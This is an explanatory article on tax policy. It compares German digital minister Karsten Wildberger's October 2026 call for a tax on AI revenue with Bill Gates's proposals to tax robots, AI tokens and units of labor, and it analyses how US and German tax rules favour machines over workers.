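# Karsten Wildberger's AI revenue tax and Bill Gates's robot tax compared

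## Wildberger's proposal and how it was linked to Gates

On 13 October 2026, the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* published an interview in which Karsten Wildberger, Germany's federal minister for digital affairs, called for a tax on companies' revenue from artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted the money to help pay for changes in the labor market. German news sites linked the idea to Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who has argued since 2017 that governments should tax machines that take over human work. By that afternoon, Wildberger had postponed the tax but not abandoned it.

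States raise a good part of their money from wages, through income tax and social contributions, so they lose some of that money when AI does work that people used to do. *Brauchen wir eine KI-Steuer?* (Jirmann and Hauser, 2026), a debate in the German economics magazine *Surplus* over whether the country needs an AI tax, starts from this loss. Gates makes the same point about income tax.

An AI revenue tax is a tax on what companies earn from selling AI products and services in a country, regardless of profit. A robot tax is any tax that makes replacing workers with machines more expensive, whether the state charges it on robots, on AI use or on the labor that the machines replace. Gates wants a robot tax. Wildberger's remarks suggest an AI revenue tax, but he never defined one, and any detailed design attributed to him is reconstructed from a few sentences.

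### What Wildberger said

Wildberger stated the core of his proposal in a single sentence to the *Tagesspiegel*: "We have to tax the extremely high revenue from this technology." He went on to say that the money could finance the *Umbau*, the rebuilding of the labor market, and ended with "das ist auch mein Ansatz", roughly "that is my approach too". Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, a dts news agency report from six o'clock that morning, quotes the sentence in full.

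Revenue is all the money that comes in from sales, before a company subtracts its costs. A firm that sells €100 million of AI services and spends €120 million on providing them has revenue and no profit, and a tax on revenue would still reach it. In the language of public finance, revenue would be the tax base, meaning the thing on which the state charges the tax. (German towns levy a dog tax on each dog; the dog is the base, and the owner's income doesn't matter.)

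News reports of the interview differ more than they seem to on whose revenue Wildberger wants to tax. dpa-AFX's *Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) reports that he wants to tax revenue made with AI in Germany. The dts report refers to taxes on AI business, while the technology site ComputerBase narrowed the proposal to the revenue of AI companies. The wording determines whether a law firm that drafts its contracts with a chatbot would pay, because the firm makes revenue "with AI" but is not an AI company. Wildberger's own phrase, revenue "with this technology", fits either reading.

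Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, a critical commentary on the German AI site KIberblick, also quotes the minister as demanding in the interview that companies pay tax in Germany when growth and value arise there. Cornelißen sees in this an older question, only marginally related to AI, about where large platforms should pay tax on the value they create. That seems right, since a government could meet the demand without any new tax by stopping companies from moving profits out of the country. Wildberger may have meant something closer to this all along, and the word "revenue" may have suggested more than he intended, but he did say that Germany had to tax revenue.

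Wildberger was clearer about the spending. He wanted the money to go to retraining and new kinds of work, for example in the skilled trades or care. Politically, at least, he earmarked the tax, meaning that he tied its revenue to a stated purpose. It is unclear from the reports whether he wanted a legally separate fund or merely thought that higher tax revenue would let the government pay for more retraining. He did not expect the tax to cover the whole cost, since he also named growth as a source of money.

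Wildberger said that AI will bring more employment in the long run, "but in different jobs than today". He said companies that grow with AI are currently adding jobs, though he would not guarantee that this will last. He also argued that future growth will come only with AI and will no longer lead to the occupations people know. He therefore wanted to fund the transition, since a clerk who loses her job needs time and training before she can start as an electrician or a nurse. On this view there is no reason to slow AI down, because slower adoption would mean less growth, which was his other source of money.

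Wildberger had also said in March that an unconditional basic income could become part of the answer to upheaval caused by AI. In October he dropped the term, which he considered loaded, but said he would still look closely at the concept. The agency reports do not connect this with the tax, and a basic income would cost far more than retraining courses.

### How Gates came into it

The technology news site heise online linked the proposal to Gates early, at about 8:15 that morning, in a two-sentence summary of its own article. According to heise online's *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026), Gates has long called for taxes on robots and AI, and the German minister has similar ideas ("ähnliche Vorstellungen"). This resemblance doesn't show whether Wildberger had Gates in mind.

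Frischholz went further that evening in ComputerBase's *Umbau des Arbeitsmarktes finanzieren*. He quoted the sentence about taxing revenue and then wrote that the minister was referring to Gates. He explained that Gates has long warned of job losses and growing inequality and therefore wants a tax on robotics and AI to reduce the incentive to replace people with machines.

The coverage does not make clear whether Wildberger brought up Gates himself or the interviewers put Gates's proposal to him. Frischholz does not quote the question that led to the answer, and the dts and AFP reports do not mention Gates. The best clue is the word *auch* in "das ist auch mein Ansatz". Its most natural reading is that Wildberger shares an approach somebody else already holds, which fits Frischholz's account regardless of who mentioned Gates first. But according to the dts report, Wildberger would pay for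 the rebuilding out of growth "but also" out of taxes on AI business, so *auch* may only mean that the tax is his approach in addition to growth.

Whether Wildberger was endorsing Gates by name matters little. Either way, the approach he endorsed in his own sentence was to tax AI revenue and spend the money on the labor market. He did not mention discouraging employers from replacing workers in that sentence.

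A tax meant to make employers think twice is what economists call a corrective tax. It puts a price on harm that the payer would otherwise ignore, to change the payer's behavior. A charge on plastic bags, for example, encourages shoppers to bring their own. Gates's tax is partly corrective. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that a tax on robots and AI tokens would "slow the rush away from human labor a little". Tokens are the small units of text or data in which companies meter and sell AI use.

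But Gates also wants the revenue, and the same sentence of his essay goes on to mention retraining and a stronger safety net. He had combined the two aims nine years earlier. Delaney (2017), then editor-in-chief of the business news site Quartz, reported from an interview with him that a robot tax could temporarily slow the spread of automation and fund other work, such as caring for elderly people. Wildberger's example of care work is very similar.

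Wildberger and Gates share a plan for spending the tax money. ComputerBase instead saw the resemblance in the aim of slowing the replacement of workers. Gates has that aim, but no report of the interview attributes it to Wildberger. The full interview may well include remarks that the news agencies left out. Still, Wildberger expects all future growth to come from AI, so it would be odd for him to want less of it.

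### The retreat on the same day

ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) carried the demand at 7:12 in the morning, along with a warning from the economist Marcel Fratzscher, who wanted more state control of AI and spoke of a "threat to our existence". About nine hours later the news was the opposite. "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes," Wildberger told the broadcasters RTL and ntv.

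Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*, another dts report, gives the fullest account of these remarks. Wildberger proposed letting growth come first, which he said did not require an additional tax. He said strong growth would bring in more money, which the state would need, and added, "And the other thing we'll discuss then." He also said the government would hold strategic talks about the right regulatory framework.

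When the interviewer asked whether Germany should mainly tax the big technology companies, Wildberger answered that this was a discussion one could have. But he questioned how Germany could tax something when it does not control the value creation behind it. He argued that the country first had to develop its own technologies and digital business models and become stronger in platforms and payment systems, where it had missed out on too much value and, as a result, lost jobs and tax revenue.

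The remark is weaker than it sounds as an argument against taxing AI revenue. A tax on profits depends on the profits arising in Germany, but a tax on sales needs only a German customer. Value-added tax already works that way when someone in Hamburg subscribes to foreign software. The remark makes better sense as a statement of priorities, and it fits the *Tagesspiegel* interview, in which he had called dependence on foreign deep tech the greatest risk Germany faces.

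Wildberger was blunter at the German employers' conference. According to Cornelißen, who relies on the business daily *Handelsblatt*, he said that "we have enough taxes" and called the debate about his interview a "difficult abridgement" of his remarks.

Wildberger softened his proposal in less than a working day but stopped short of withdrawing it. In the morning's newspaper interview, he said that Germany had to have the tax. He was already saying that the state needed money before it could pay for the rebuilding, that this required growth, and that Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed. On television, he said the tax was something to discuss once growth had filled the treasury, presumably through existing taxes. He did not rule out a later tax, as AFP reported in Unternehmen-Heute's *Mögliche Steuer auf KI-Umsätze*. Frischholz's article, which appeared at 18:40, still presented the firmest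 version of the proposal.

### The coalition after October

The proposal was criticised at once. In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, Kipper (2026) cited experts who thought an AI tax would not address the real cause of the welfare state's money problems. Yet at the end of October, after Wildberger's own enthusiasm had faded, a more senior member of his party backed the idea. Karin Prien, the federal minister for education and family affairs, is deputy leader of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the conservative party of Merz and Wildberger. Asked about taxing AI, she replied "Of course" and added that Germany had to arrive at new forms of taxation (dpa-AFX, *CDU-Vize Prien für KI-Besteuerung*, 2026).

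Her reasoning differed from Wildberger's. She told the magazine *Stern* that the state must also tax value creation where it runs essentially through AI. She said this amid expected job losses and questions about how AI will affect young people starting their careers. *Ministerin Prien spricht sich für eine KI-Steuer aus, die Union ist uneins* (SecurityDog, 2026), a forum post summarizing a report by the public broadcaster's news program *Tagesschau*, describes the others' positions at that point. Economics minister Katherina Reiche, also of the CDU, wanted Germany to introduce AI before taxing it. Merz was rather critical. The Social Democrats (SPD), the CDU's coalition partner, sounded more open, and their parliamentary group had said in September that it supported fair taxation of the profits. The coalition had no concrete plans.

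Wildberger talked about taxing revenue, Prien about taxing value creation, and the SPD group about taxing profits. These are different tax bases, and a company can have a great deal of revenue and no profit. Politicians rarely choose such words with legal precision, so the differences may not reflect worked-out positions. But people who agree that Germany should "tax AI" have not yet agreed on what to tax.

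The line-up was much the same three weeks later. On 21 November, Jirmann and Hauser's debate in *Surplus* opened with Prien and Wildberger in favor, Reiche and Merz against, and finance minister Lars Klingbeil of the SPD planning to have the proposals examined. Klingbeil's position is mild but important, because federal tax bills normally come from his ministry, not Wildberger's. Merz's opposition also limits what can be inferred from Wildberger's October claim, since the chancellor may well agree that growth has to come first without committing himself to what should follow.

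On 24 November, Wildberger slowed the debate again. He regarded a tax on AI as only a long-term option, since companies first had to put AI to use (*Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe*, 2026). Three days earlier, *Surplus* had listed him among the tax's supporters. Both descriptions are fair, since he supports the tax in principle but opposes introducing it now.

### What he left open

Wildberger named no rate, base or timetable, as Cornelißen pointed out the day after the interview. The news reports also mention no exemption for companies below a certain size. Each of these choices can turn the proposal into a different tax, so they are more than details for officials to fill in later.

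The rate determines whether the tax would raise a significant amount. On a billion euros of AI sales in Germany, a 1 percent rate would raise €10 million and a 10 percent rate €100 million, assuming that nobody buys less or moves the sale elsewhere. Wildberger gave no figure for the cost of retraining, so there is no revenue target from which to calculate a rate.

The tax base is harder to define. Cornelißen expects that in a few years almost every piece of software will contain an AI model, and that any line between AI revenue and other revenue will be permanently disputed. It is unclear, for example, whether revenue from a word processor with a built-in assistant would count in full, in part or not at all. The threshold is also politically difficult. In the same interview, Wildberger praised European developers such as Mistral in Paris and Black Forest Labs in Germany, which would also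 have to pay a tax on all AI revenue. With a high enough threshold, the tax might reach only a handful of large companies, most of them American.

Even then, the large companies might not be the ones who bear the tax. Economists use the term incidence for who ultimately bears a tax after prices and wages have adjusted, which can differ from who sends in the money. An AI company could charge its German customers more, so the firms that employ German workers would bear part of the cost of retraining them. Wildberger did not address this when the question of the technology giants came up.

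Wildberger's timetable for the tax is "growth first", but he did not say how much growth would be enough or whether a sharp rise in unemployment would bring the tax forward. Such a rise is a difficult case for his position, because retraining would be most urgent then, and a government that had waited for growth might have the least money to pay for it.

With these gaps in mind, the two proposals compare as follows.

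| | Wildberger, October 2026 | Gates, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Pay for the rebuilding of the labor market | Slow the move away from human labor a little, and raise money |
| Tax base | Revenue from AI, with no further definition | Robots and AI tokens |
| Use of the money | Retraining and new work, for example in skilled trades and care | Retraining and a stronger safety net |

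## What Gates proposes and how it has changed since 2017

Gates had argued for a robot tax for nine years before German news sites connected him with Wildberger. His complaint is still that the state collects tax when a person does a job and loses it when a machine takes over. But he has changed what he wants to tax. In 2017 he talked about robots in factories. In August 2026 he added AI tokens, and a month later he suggested taxing the work itself, no matter who or what does it.

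### The robot in the factory

In the 2017 interview, Quartz asked Gates about taxing the installation of robots in factories and using the money to train the workers they displace. Gates replied that when a person does $50,000 worth of work in a factory, the government collects income tax and social security tax on that income. If a robot does the same work, he said in Delaney's transcript, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level."

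A robot has no salary on which to base a "similar" tax. The government could use the salary of the worker it replaced, but a newly built factory may never have employed anyone for the job. Gates didn't address this problem, and he didn't insist on taxing the robot itself. In the interview, as quoted in ITPro's *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates*, he said there were many ways to raise more tax from the extra productivity. Some could come from the profits companies make by saving labor, and some "directly in some type of robot tax".

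Gates was fairly hopeful about the workers whom robots replaced. Schools and elderly care were short of people, and he thought society would be better off if displaced workers moved into such jobs. He expected machines to take over warehouse work, driving and room cleaning within 20 years, and to become capable of replacing people in many of these jobs at about the same time. He therefore thought it worth slowing automation "somewhat" while governments found out which transition programs worked.

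### Tokens, payroll taxes and write-offs

By 2026 Gates was much less hopeful. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay published on 26 August, Gates (2026) called for a plan to ensure that the good AI does outweighs the bad. He no longer believed that enough new jobs would replace the old ones. In *Guest essay*, a shortened reprint, he explains that the American move from farms to offices took several generations and created jobs that required human thinking, whereas AI can substitute for the thinking too. In an interview with The New York Times, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he also said that AI would spread across the whole economy and leave little room for one industry to take in people who had lost their jobs in another.

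His argument for the tax now started from the employer's choice. An employer who hires someone pays payroll taxes, which are taxes or social contributions charged on wages. An employer who buys a robot can usually take an immediate write-off, deducting the whole price from taxable profit in the year of purchase. A company with a profit of $1 million that buys a $100,000 robot would pay tax on only $900,000 that year. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines," Gates wrote. (Companies deduct wages as well, so the nudge comes from the payroll tax and from getting the robot's whole deduction up front, although the robot will work for years.)

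The other new element was a tax on AI tokens. A tax on robots alone would not cover chatbots that answer customers' complaints, and Gates expected office jobs such as customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first affected. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, described the proposal as a tax on "the use and purchase of AI and robots". A company would pay a tax on a purchase once, but it would keep paying a tax on tokens for as long as it used the AI.

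In the tax section of the essay, which Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax* reprints, Gates named no rate and wrote that the tax would slow the move away from human labor "a little". Yet in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, he spoke of a change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime". The two remarks are hard to reconcile if both are about the token tax, but in the interview he may have meant the whole shift of taxation from labor to capital, since he had put the token tax under the heading of rebalancing the two.

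### A tax on units of labor

On 29 September, Gates described a different tax base in an interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein. "You define a unit of labour," he said, and whether a human or a robot delivers it, "you are paying the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay" (The News International, *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs*, 2026). FICA, short for the Federal Insurance Contributions Act, is the US payroll tax that funds Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health insurance programs. Employees generally pay 7.65 percent of their wages, and employers match it (TechSpot, *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes*, 2026).

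This tax is smaller than the one Gates described in 2017, which was also meant to make up for lost income tax. For the $50,000 factory worker, the employer's and worker's halves of FICA total $7,650 a year. Read literally, the tax "that a human worker would pay" is only the worker's half, or $3,825.

Charging the same payroll tax on a robot as on the worker it replaces would also leave most of the savings from automation in place. In his essay, Gates worried about a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With the employer's share of FICA, that worker costs $21.53 an hour. If the company had to pay both the employer's and the worker's shares for the robot, it would cost $13.06 an hour. The company would save $8.47 an hour instead of $11.53, so it would probably still buy the robot, and the government would collect the same $3.06 an hour as before.

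The new tax base has one advantage over tokens, because the tax would be based on work that a person could otherwise have done. But somebody would have to define the unit. If it were an hour of work, officials would need to decide how many human hours to count when a chatbot answers a thousand customers at once. Gates seemed less interested in such details than in the principle. He told Klein that a lower cost for using AI "doesn't mean society has to do that."

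### Whether the money or the slowdown comes first

Of Gates's two aims, raising money and slowing the replacement of workers, his words put the money first, although the gap has narrowed.

The 2017 interview suggests fairly clearly that Gates mainly wanted to replace lost tax revenue. He began with the lost taxes and said, "you can't just give up that income tax". He brought up slower automation only when the interviewer asked whether a tax could avoid discouraging innovation. He replied that people ought to be willing to raise taxes and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat". He seems to have seen slower adoption as an acceptable drawback, though he did see a use for the extra time. His openness to taxing profits also suggests that revenue was his main aim, since a general profits tax does little to target companies that replace people.

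The essay follows a similar order. Gates begins his case for the tax by arguing that people who work less pay less income tax, just when more of them need help. "The funds will have to come from somewhere," he writes, before turning to payroll taxes and write-offs. He ends with who should receive the assistance "however we raise money" for it, which suggests that he would accept money from another source.

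Gates's choice of remedy is further evidence that he cares about government revenue. If he only wanted to weaken the incentive to automate, he could propose cutting payroll taxes, which would make people cheaper to employ. The think tank Bruegel (2017) included this option in a review of the robot tax debate. But a payroll tax cut would reduce revenue when he already expects it to fall, which gives him a good reason to tax machines instead.

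However, Gates defends the tax by accepting some inefficiency in exchange for "keeping people employed". If he only wanted to raise money, he could propose a more efficient tax. In his 2026 interviews he also gave more weight to the incentive. Gates probably wants new tax revenue because governments will need it, and wants it from robots and AI because that would also slow job losses a little.

### Sparing medicine and education

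Gates said the tax would have to be targeted so that it did not slow "the purely beneficial uses of AI", such as making medicine and education cheaper. The condition is sensible, but it is hard to see how the tax could separate these uses from those that replace workers, because medicine often becomes cheaper when fewer people have to do the work. Gates listed triage, or deciding which patients need care first, among the tasks that AI will take over from trained workers. A hospital that used AI for triage would be using the same tokens to make medicine cheaper and to replace staff.

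An exemption for industries such as hospitals and schools would be simple to write, but it would also cover a hospital that replaced its whole billing office. An exemption by purpose would avoid this but would require someone to judge each use. In a passage quoted by the careers site Dice, the economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, doubted in 2017 that anyone could "distinguish labor-saving activities from labor-enhancing ones". He thought that even if experts could, the tax authorities might not be able to apply the distinction. Gates has not said how he would address this problem.

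### Jobs for people only

A second proposal in the essay would do much more to keep people in work. Gates wants society to set aside some jobs and tasks for humans even when machines could do them. "I've started calling this domain Human Reserved," he wrote, as quoted by The National (2026). He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads and houses but choose not to.

Some of these jobs would stay human permanently. Gates gives the example of telling a patient about an incurable disease, which he thinks a robot could do but shouldn't. Other jobs would be protected temporarily because the people in them can't easily start again, and governments might phase AI in over years or decades. Gates doubts that a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction would find work in an elder care facility fulfilling. In 2017 he was more willing to see displaced workers move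 into care. In education and mental health care, a human would be in charge and use AI.

Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first, but no more. According to GeekWire, he considered reaching that share through measures such as shorter workdays and earlier retirement, which would spread the remaining work among more people. He leaves open who would choose the jobs and how governments would stop companies from cheating. Axios adds that foreign competitors could automate the same work and sell the product for less.

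Gates has changed his mind about bans. In 2017 he called taxation "a better way to handle it than just banning some elements of it", but Human Reserved is a ban on using machines in certain jobs. The ban may also explain why he is content for the tax to slow things only "a little". A company that can save $8 an hour by automating will usually do so despite a modest tax, but it couldn't legally automate a job covered by the ban.

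### The critics and Gates's reply

Gates answered his critics in two sentences of the essay. He wrote that they point out the tax is "not optimally efficient in an economic sense" but overlook "the broader value of work for individuals and society". He thinks society can accept "a little inefficiency" because innovation is speeding up. He was answering objections that economists had been making since 2017. Newer critics responded only after the essay was published, so his reply fits some critics' objections better than others.

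Summers (2017), in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, agreed with Gates that the problem was grave but thought he had gone "seriously astray" on the solution. Summers saw no logic in singling out robots when the kiosks that print boarding passes also replace workers. Gates had touched on this problem in the Quartz interview, where he mentioned self-ordering in restaurants and asked, "what do you call that?" Adding tokens to the tax would cover AI software, but an ordinary kiosk uses no tokens and is hardly a robot, so only a tax on units of labor would cover it.

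Summers's larger objection was that the tax would make society poorer. Reason's *Robot Tax = Protectionism Against Progress* quotes his example, in which 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100. If the tax is high enough, nobody builds the robots, and society loses extra output that it could have shared. Summers called this "protectionism against progress". He saw as much of a case for subsidizing such machines as for taxing them, because innovators capture only a small part of the benefit they create.

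Summers's objection is about output, and Gates replies that a job gives people things that a share of the output does not, including dignity and social connection. The robots in Summers's example would also still be worth building under a low tax. But Summers's own proposals value work too, and they don't require a tax on robots. *Bill Gates' Idea for a Robot Tax Called 'Extremely Misguided'* (Kessler, 2017) reports that he favored education and retraining, and suggested wage subsidies and direct government employment for some workers. Gates would have to show that taxing machines protects jobs better than subsidizing workers does, which he hasn't tried to do.

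The reply is weaker against an objection from Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school. In *No, Robots Should Not Be Taxed*, Seamans (2017) accepted that automation required governments to rethink taxes. But robots complement workers in some cases, so a company with robots needs more people to work alongside them. He argued that a robot tax would lead to less hiring and slower wage growth in those cases, in a passage quoted by Pringle (2026) in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots*. If he is right, society would accept the inefficiency of Gates's tax and get fewer jobs in return. Pointing to the value of work doesn't answer this objection and, if anything, strengthens it.

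Gates can say that the facts have changed, since Seamans based his judgment on "the data we currently have" in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. We can learn little from a welding robot that needs an operator about AI that can do the operator's job too. Still, Seamans kept his view in a later article for the Brookings Institution, reported in Axios' *The case against taxing robots* (2021). He argued that defining a robot is difficult and that a tax might hit manufacturing hardest simply because robots are easier to identify there. He wanted governments to address the disparities between taxes on capital and labor instead. That is close to Gates's own complaint about payroll taxes and write-offs, so they disagree mostly about the remedy.

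Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects the diagnosis. His company sells the chips that much of the AI industry depends on, so he is unlikely to welcome a tax on their use. Two days after the essay appeared, Pringle (2026), in *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, reported his view that AI would be a "net job creator". Huang said that productive companies don't lay people off, but invest, grow and hire because they have ambitions. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, has made a similar argument since 2017 and objects to taxing "production tools instead of their profits", as Manufacturing Dive reports.

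The point about inefficiency doesn't answer Huang's argument, because if AI creates more jobs than it destroys, there is no need to pay to keep people employed. Gates's forecast that this time no industry will be left to absorb the workers does answer it. Neither man can prove his forecast, but Huang's reasoning has a gap. A company that becomes more productive may hire because it has taken customers from rivals, who then lay people off, so hiring at successful companies doesn't show what will happen to total employment. Huang also accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and that society should support the people in them, and he favors taxes in general. He could share Gates's second aim, raising money for displaced workers, without wanting a tax on tokens.

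In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) agrees with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base behind the safety net. But he expects two of the three remedies in Gates's essay to fail and argues for an alternative. The three remedies are the tax, Human Reserved, and new national and international institutions to deal with AI, so Etzioni must reject at least one of the first two.

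Gates's willingness to "afford a little inefficiency" supports a tax that works but reduces efficiency. It doesn't answer someone who expects the tax to fail. A tax on tokens could miss its target, because a company would pay it on all the AI it uses, whether or not anybody has lost a job. Gates acknowledges this problem in his condition about medicine and education but doesn't solve it. Taxing the unit of labor he described to Klein a month later comes closer, because the tax would depend on the work done rather than the tokens used. Even then, officials would have to decide whether software that writes up a nurse's notes was delivering a unit of labor, and the answer might depend on whether the hospital would otherwise have hired a typist.

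## The tax advantage of machines over workers

Gates argues for a robot tax partly on the grounds that the tax system already favors machines, and he is right that it does. Most of the advantage comes from payroll tax, and rather little from the immediate write-off of machines. His argument therefore fits Germany better than the United States, because contributions on wages are much higher in Germany.

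### A worker, a machine and a metered service

An American company that pays a worker $50,000 a year owes another $3,825 in payroll tax, so the worker costs it $53,825. From the $50,000, the company withholds the worker's half of the payroll tax and some income tax. It deducts the full $53,825 from its taxable profit, since wages and payroll taxes are business expenses.

The payroll tax makes the worker more expensive even after the deduction. Suppose a machine could do the same work for $50,000 a year, all of it deductible. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction lowers the net cost of the worker to $42,522 and that of the machine to $39,500. The worker still costs 7.65 percent more, because the deduction reduces both costs by the same proportion and the payroll tax applies only to the worker.

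Machines last for years, so without an immediate write-off, companies have to spread the deduction over a machine's useful life. This is called depreciation. The same applies to a software license that a company buys outright.

A company that buys AI by the token deducts the bill as a running expense, like electricity, as it uses the service. There is no asset to write off, so the company gets the quick deduction without any special rule. It also owes no payroll tax on the purchase. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) find it ironic that replacing workers with AI takes money from the programs that could support those workers.

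### Why an immediate write-off cancels the tax on a normal return

Suppose investors can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, which economists call the normal return. A company buys a machine for $100,000 that brings in $105,000 a year later and is then worthless. If the company deducts the price only when the machine wears out, it has a taxable profit of $5,000 and pays $1,050 in tax. Its investors earn 3.95 percent after tax.

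With an immediate write-off, the company saves $21,000 in tax when it buys the machine, so its investors put up only $79,000. A year later it owes tax on the whole $105,000, or $22,050. That leaves $82,950, which is 5 percent more than the investors put in. In effect, the state paid 21 percent of the price and received 21 percent of the proceeds, so it earned the same 5 percent on its share and took nothing from the investors' return.

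The US Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) also states that the immediate deduction offsets the present value of the later taxes, so the effective tax rate at the firm level is zero.

The state still collects tax on exceptional profits. If the machine brings in $120,000, the state receives $25,200, more than the $22,050 it needed for a normal return on its share. A company that borrows to buy the machine can face an effective tax rate below zero on the normal return, because it deducts the full price at once and then deducts the interest too, even though that return already bears no tax.

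### Whether the US tax code leads to too much automation

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) provides the main academic support for Gates's premise. It models the economy as a range of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. Companies assign each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper after tax. At some point in the range the costs are equal, and taxes on labor shift that point so that machines take over more tasks.

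Suppose a worker can do a task for $100 and a machine can do it for $103. If payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $107.65, the company saves $4.65 by buying the machine, although the machine uses more resources than the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation with little gain in productivity "so-so automation". It displaces workers without making society much richer, and can sometimes make society poorer.

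To measure how far the tax system tilts these decisions, they calculated an effective tax rate on labor, the gap between what a worker costs and what the worker gets. They added the employer and employee halves of the payroll tax (15.3 percent in total) to an average income tax of about 10 percent for people below the top 5 percent of earners. They also allowed for workers valuing a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at only about 65 cents. The resulting rate was 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent if one counts the government support that people lose when they find work.

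The effective tax rate on machines is based on the difference between the return a company must earn on an investment and what its investors keep. It accounts for corporate tax, investors' personal taxes, write-offs and interest deductions. For equipment and software, the rate was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after a 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

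They then used their model to find which tax rates would serve people best if the government had to raise the same revenue. In the model, the best rates taxed labor less than machines. They also tried an automation tax, in case the government could not correct the ordinary rates. This was an extra tax on machines only in tasks where people still have a comparative advantage.

| Policy in the model | Tax on labor | Tax on equipment and software | Automation tax | Change in employment |
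|---|---|---|---|---|
| US system in the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | Baseline |
| Best ordinary tax rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% |
| Automation tax and lower tax on machines | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% |
| Automation tax and lower tax on labor | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% |

If ordinary taxes were set at the best rates, companies would automate 4.1 percent fewer tasks, and labor's share of national income would rise by 0.78 percentage points. Welfare would rise modestly, by the equivalent of 0.38 percent more consumption. An automation tax would be unnecessary, because prices would already lead companies to automate the right tasks.

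This only partly supports Gates. The model supports his diagnosis, but the best remedy in it is to correct the existing taxes. The next best is to tax some robots while exempting, or even subsidizing, machines that are far better than people at their task. Acemoglu and colleagues also estimate that the cuts in taxes on equipment and software between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost $162,851 per job created, and that spending the same money on labor tax cuts would have cost $45,954 per job.

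The results depend heavily on how much people would save and invest if the state taxed the returns more. A government should generally put lower taxes on whatever shrinks most when taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds about as strongly as the supply of labor, with elasticities of 0.65 and 0.7. The figure for capital means that its supply grows by 0.65 percent when the after-tax return rises by 1 percent. They also assume that flaws in the labor market already hold employment down, which is another reason to tax labor lightly.

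Eric Zwick, an economist who discussed the paper at its presentation, cited an earlier study that put the elasticity of capital between 6 and 14. Another participant, Robert Hall, suggested that if the supply of capital were infinitely elastic, the best tax rate on it would be around 10 percent, which is the rate the paper measured for the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the best studies found an elasticity of about 0.7, though he agreed this number was very uncertain. Lawrence Katz of Harvard worried that capital moves between countries too easily for the elasticity to be that low.

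This dispute doesn't change the finding that the US taxes labor more heavily than machines, but it affects the estimate of how many jobs the country would gain by changing that. I would therefore treat the 4 percent as an illustration rather than a forecast.

The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, raises a different objection, that the paper's view of self-checkout machines omits the productive work employees can do once they no longer have to serve at the till. But displaced workers do move to other tasks in the paper's model, and society gains little from the move when the machine was barely worth buying.

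### US write-offs since the 2017 law

The 2017 law let companies write off the full price of most equipment and software from 2018 to 2022. The share they could write off then fell each year, reaching 40 percent in 2025, and would have fallen to zero in 2027. In 2025 Congress permanently restored the full write-off in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. According to the IRS (2026), the restored write-off covers eligible property that companies acquired after 19 January 2025.

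The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law cut the effective tax rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent and the rate on prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. These figures assume a typical mix of borrowing and shareholders' money. The agency's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) gives a rate of 9.3 percent for equipment financed by shareholders and minus 21.2 percent for equipment bought entirely with debt. The negative rate means that the tax system subsidizes the purchase.

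The rate on research is even lower, at minus 47.2 percent, because companies get a tax credit as well as an immediate deduction. That helps firms that develop AI more than firms that only use it. But companies can also immediately deduct the cost of training their staff. The estimated rate on that investment is 1.8 percent, the same as for software, so the profit tax gives companies no reason to prefer software to training.

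Comparing the 3.3 percent rate for equipment with the 25.5 percent rate for labor makes the gap look larger than it is. The labor rate applies to the whole cost of a worker, while the equipment rate applies only to the return on a machine, which is a small part of the cost of using it.

Suppose investors want 4 percent a year after tax and a $100 machine loses $14 of its value each year, close to the average for US equipment in the Acemoglu paper. Without tax, the machine has to earn $18 a year. With a 20 percent tax on the return, it has to earn $19, because investors need $5 before tax to keep $4. Cutting the tax from 20 percent, the effective rate in 2000, to zero would therefore make the machine only about 5 percent cheaper to use. The percentage saving is smaller for software because it loses value faster.

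The official estimates are just as modest. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the 2025 changes to write-offs lowered the cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent, which implies 1.4 percent more investment. Zwick argued that earlier write-offs were also worth little when interest rates were low, because they changed when a company took its deductions but not how much it deducted.

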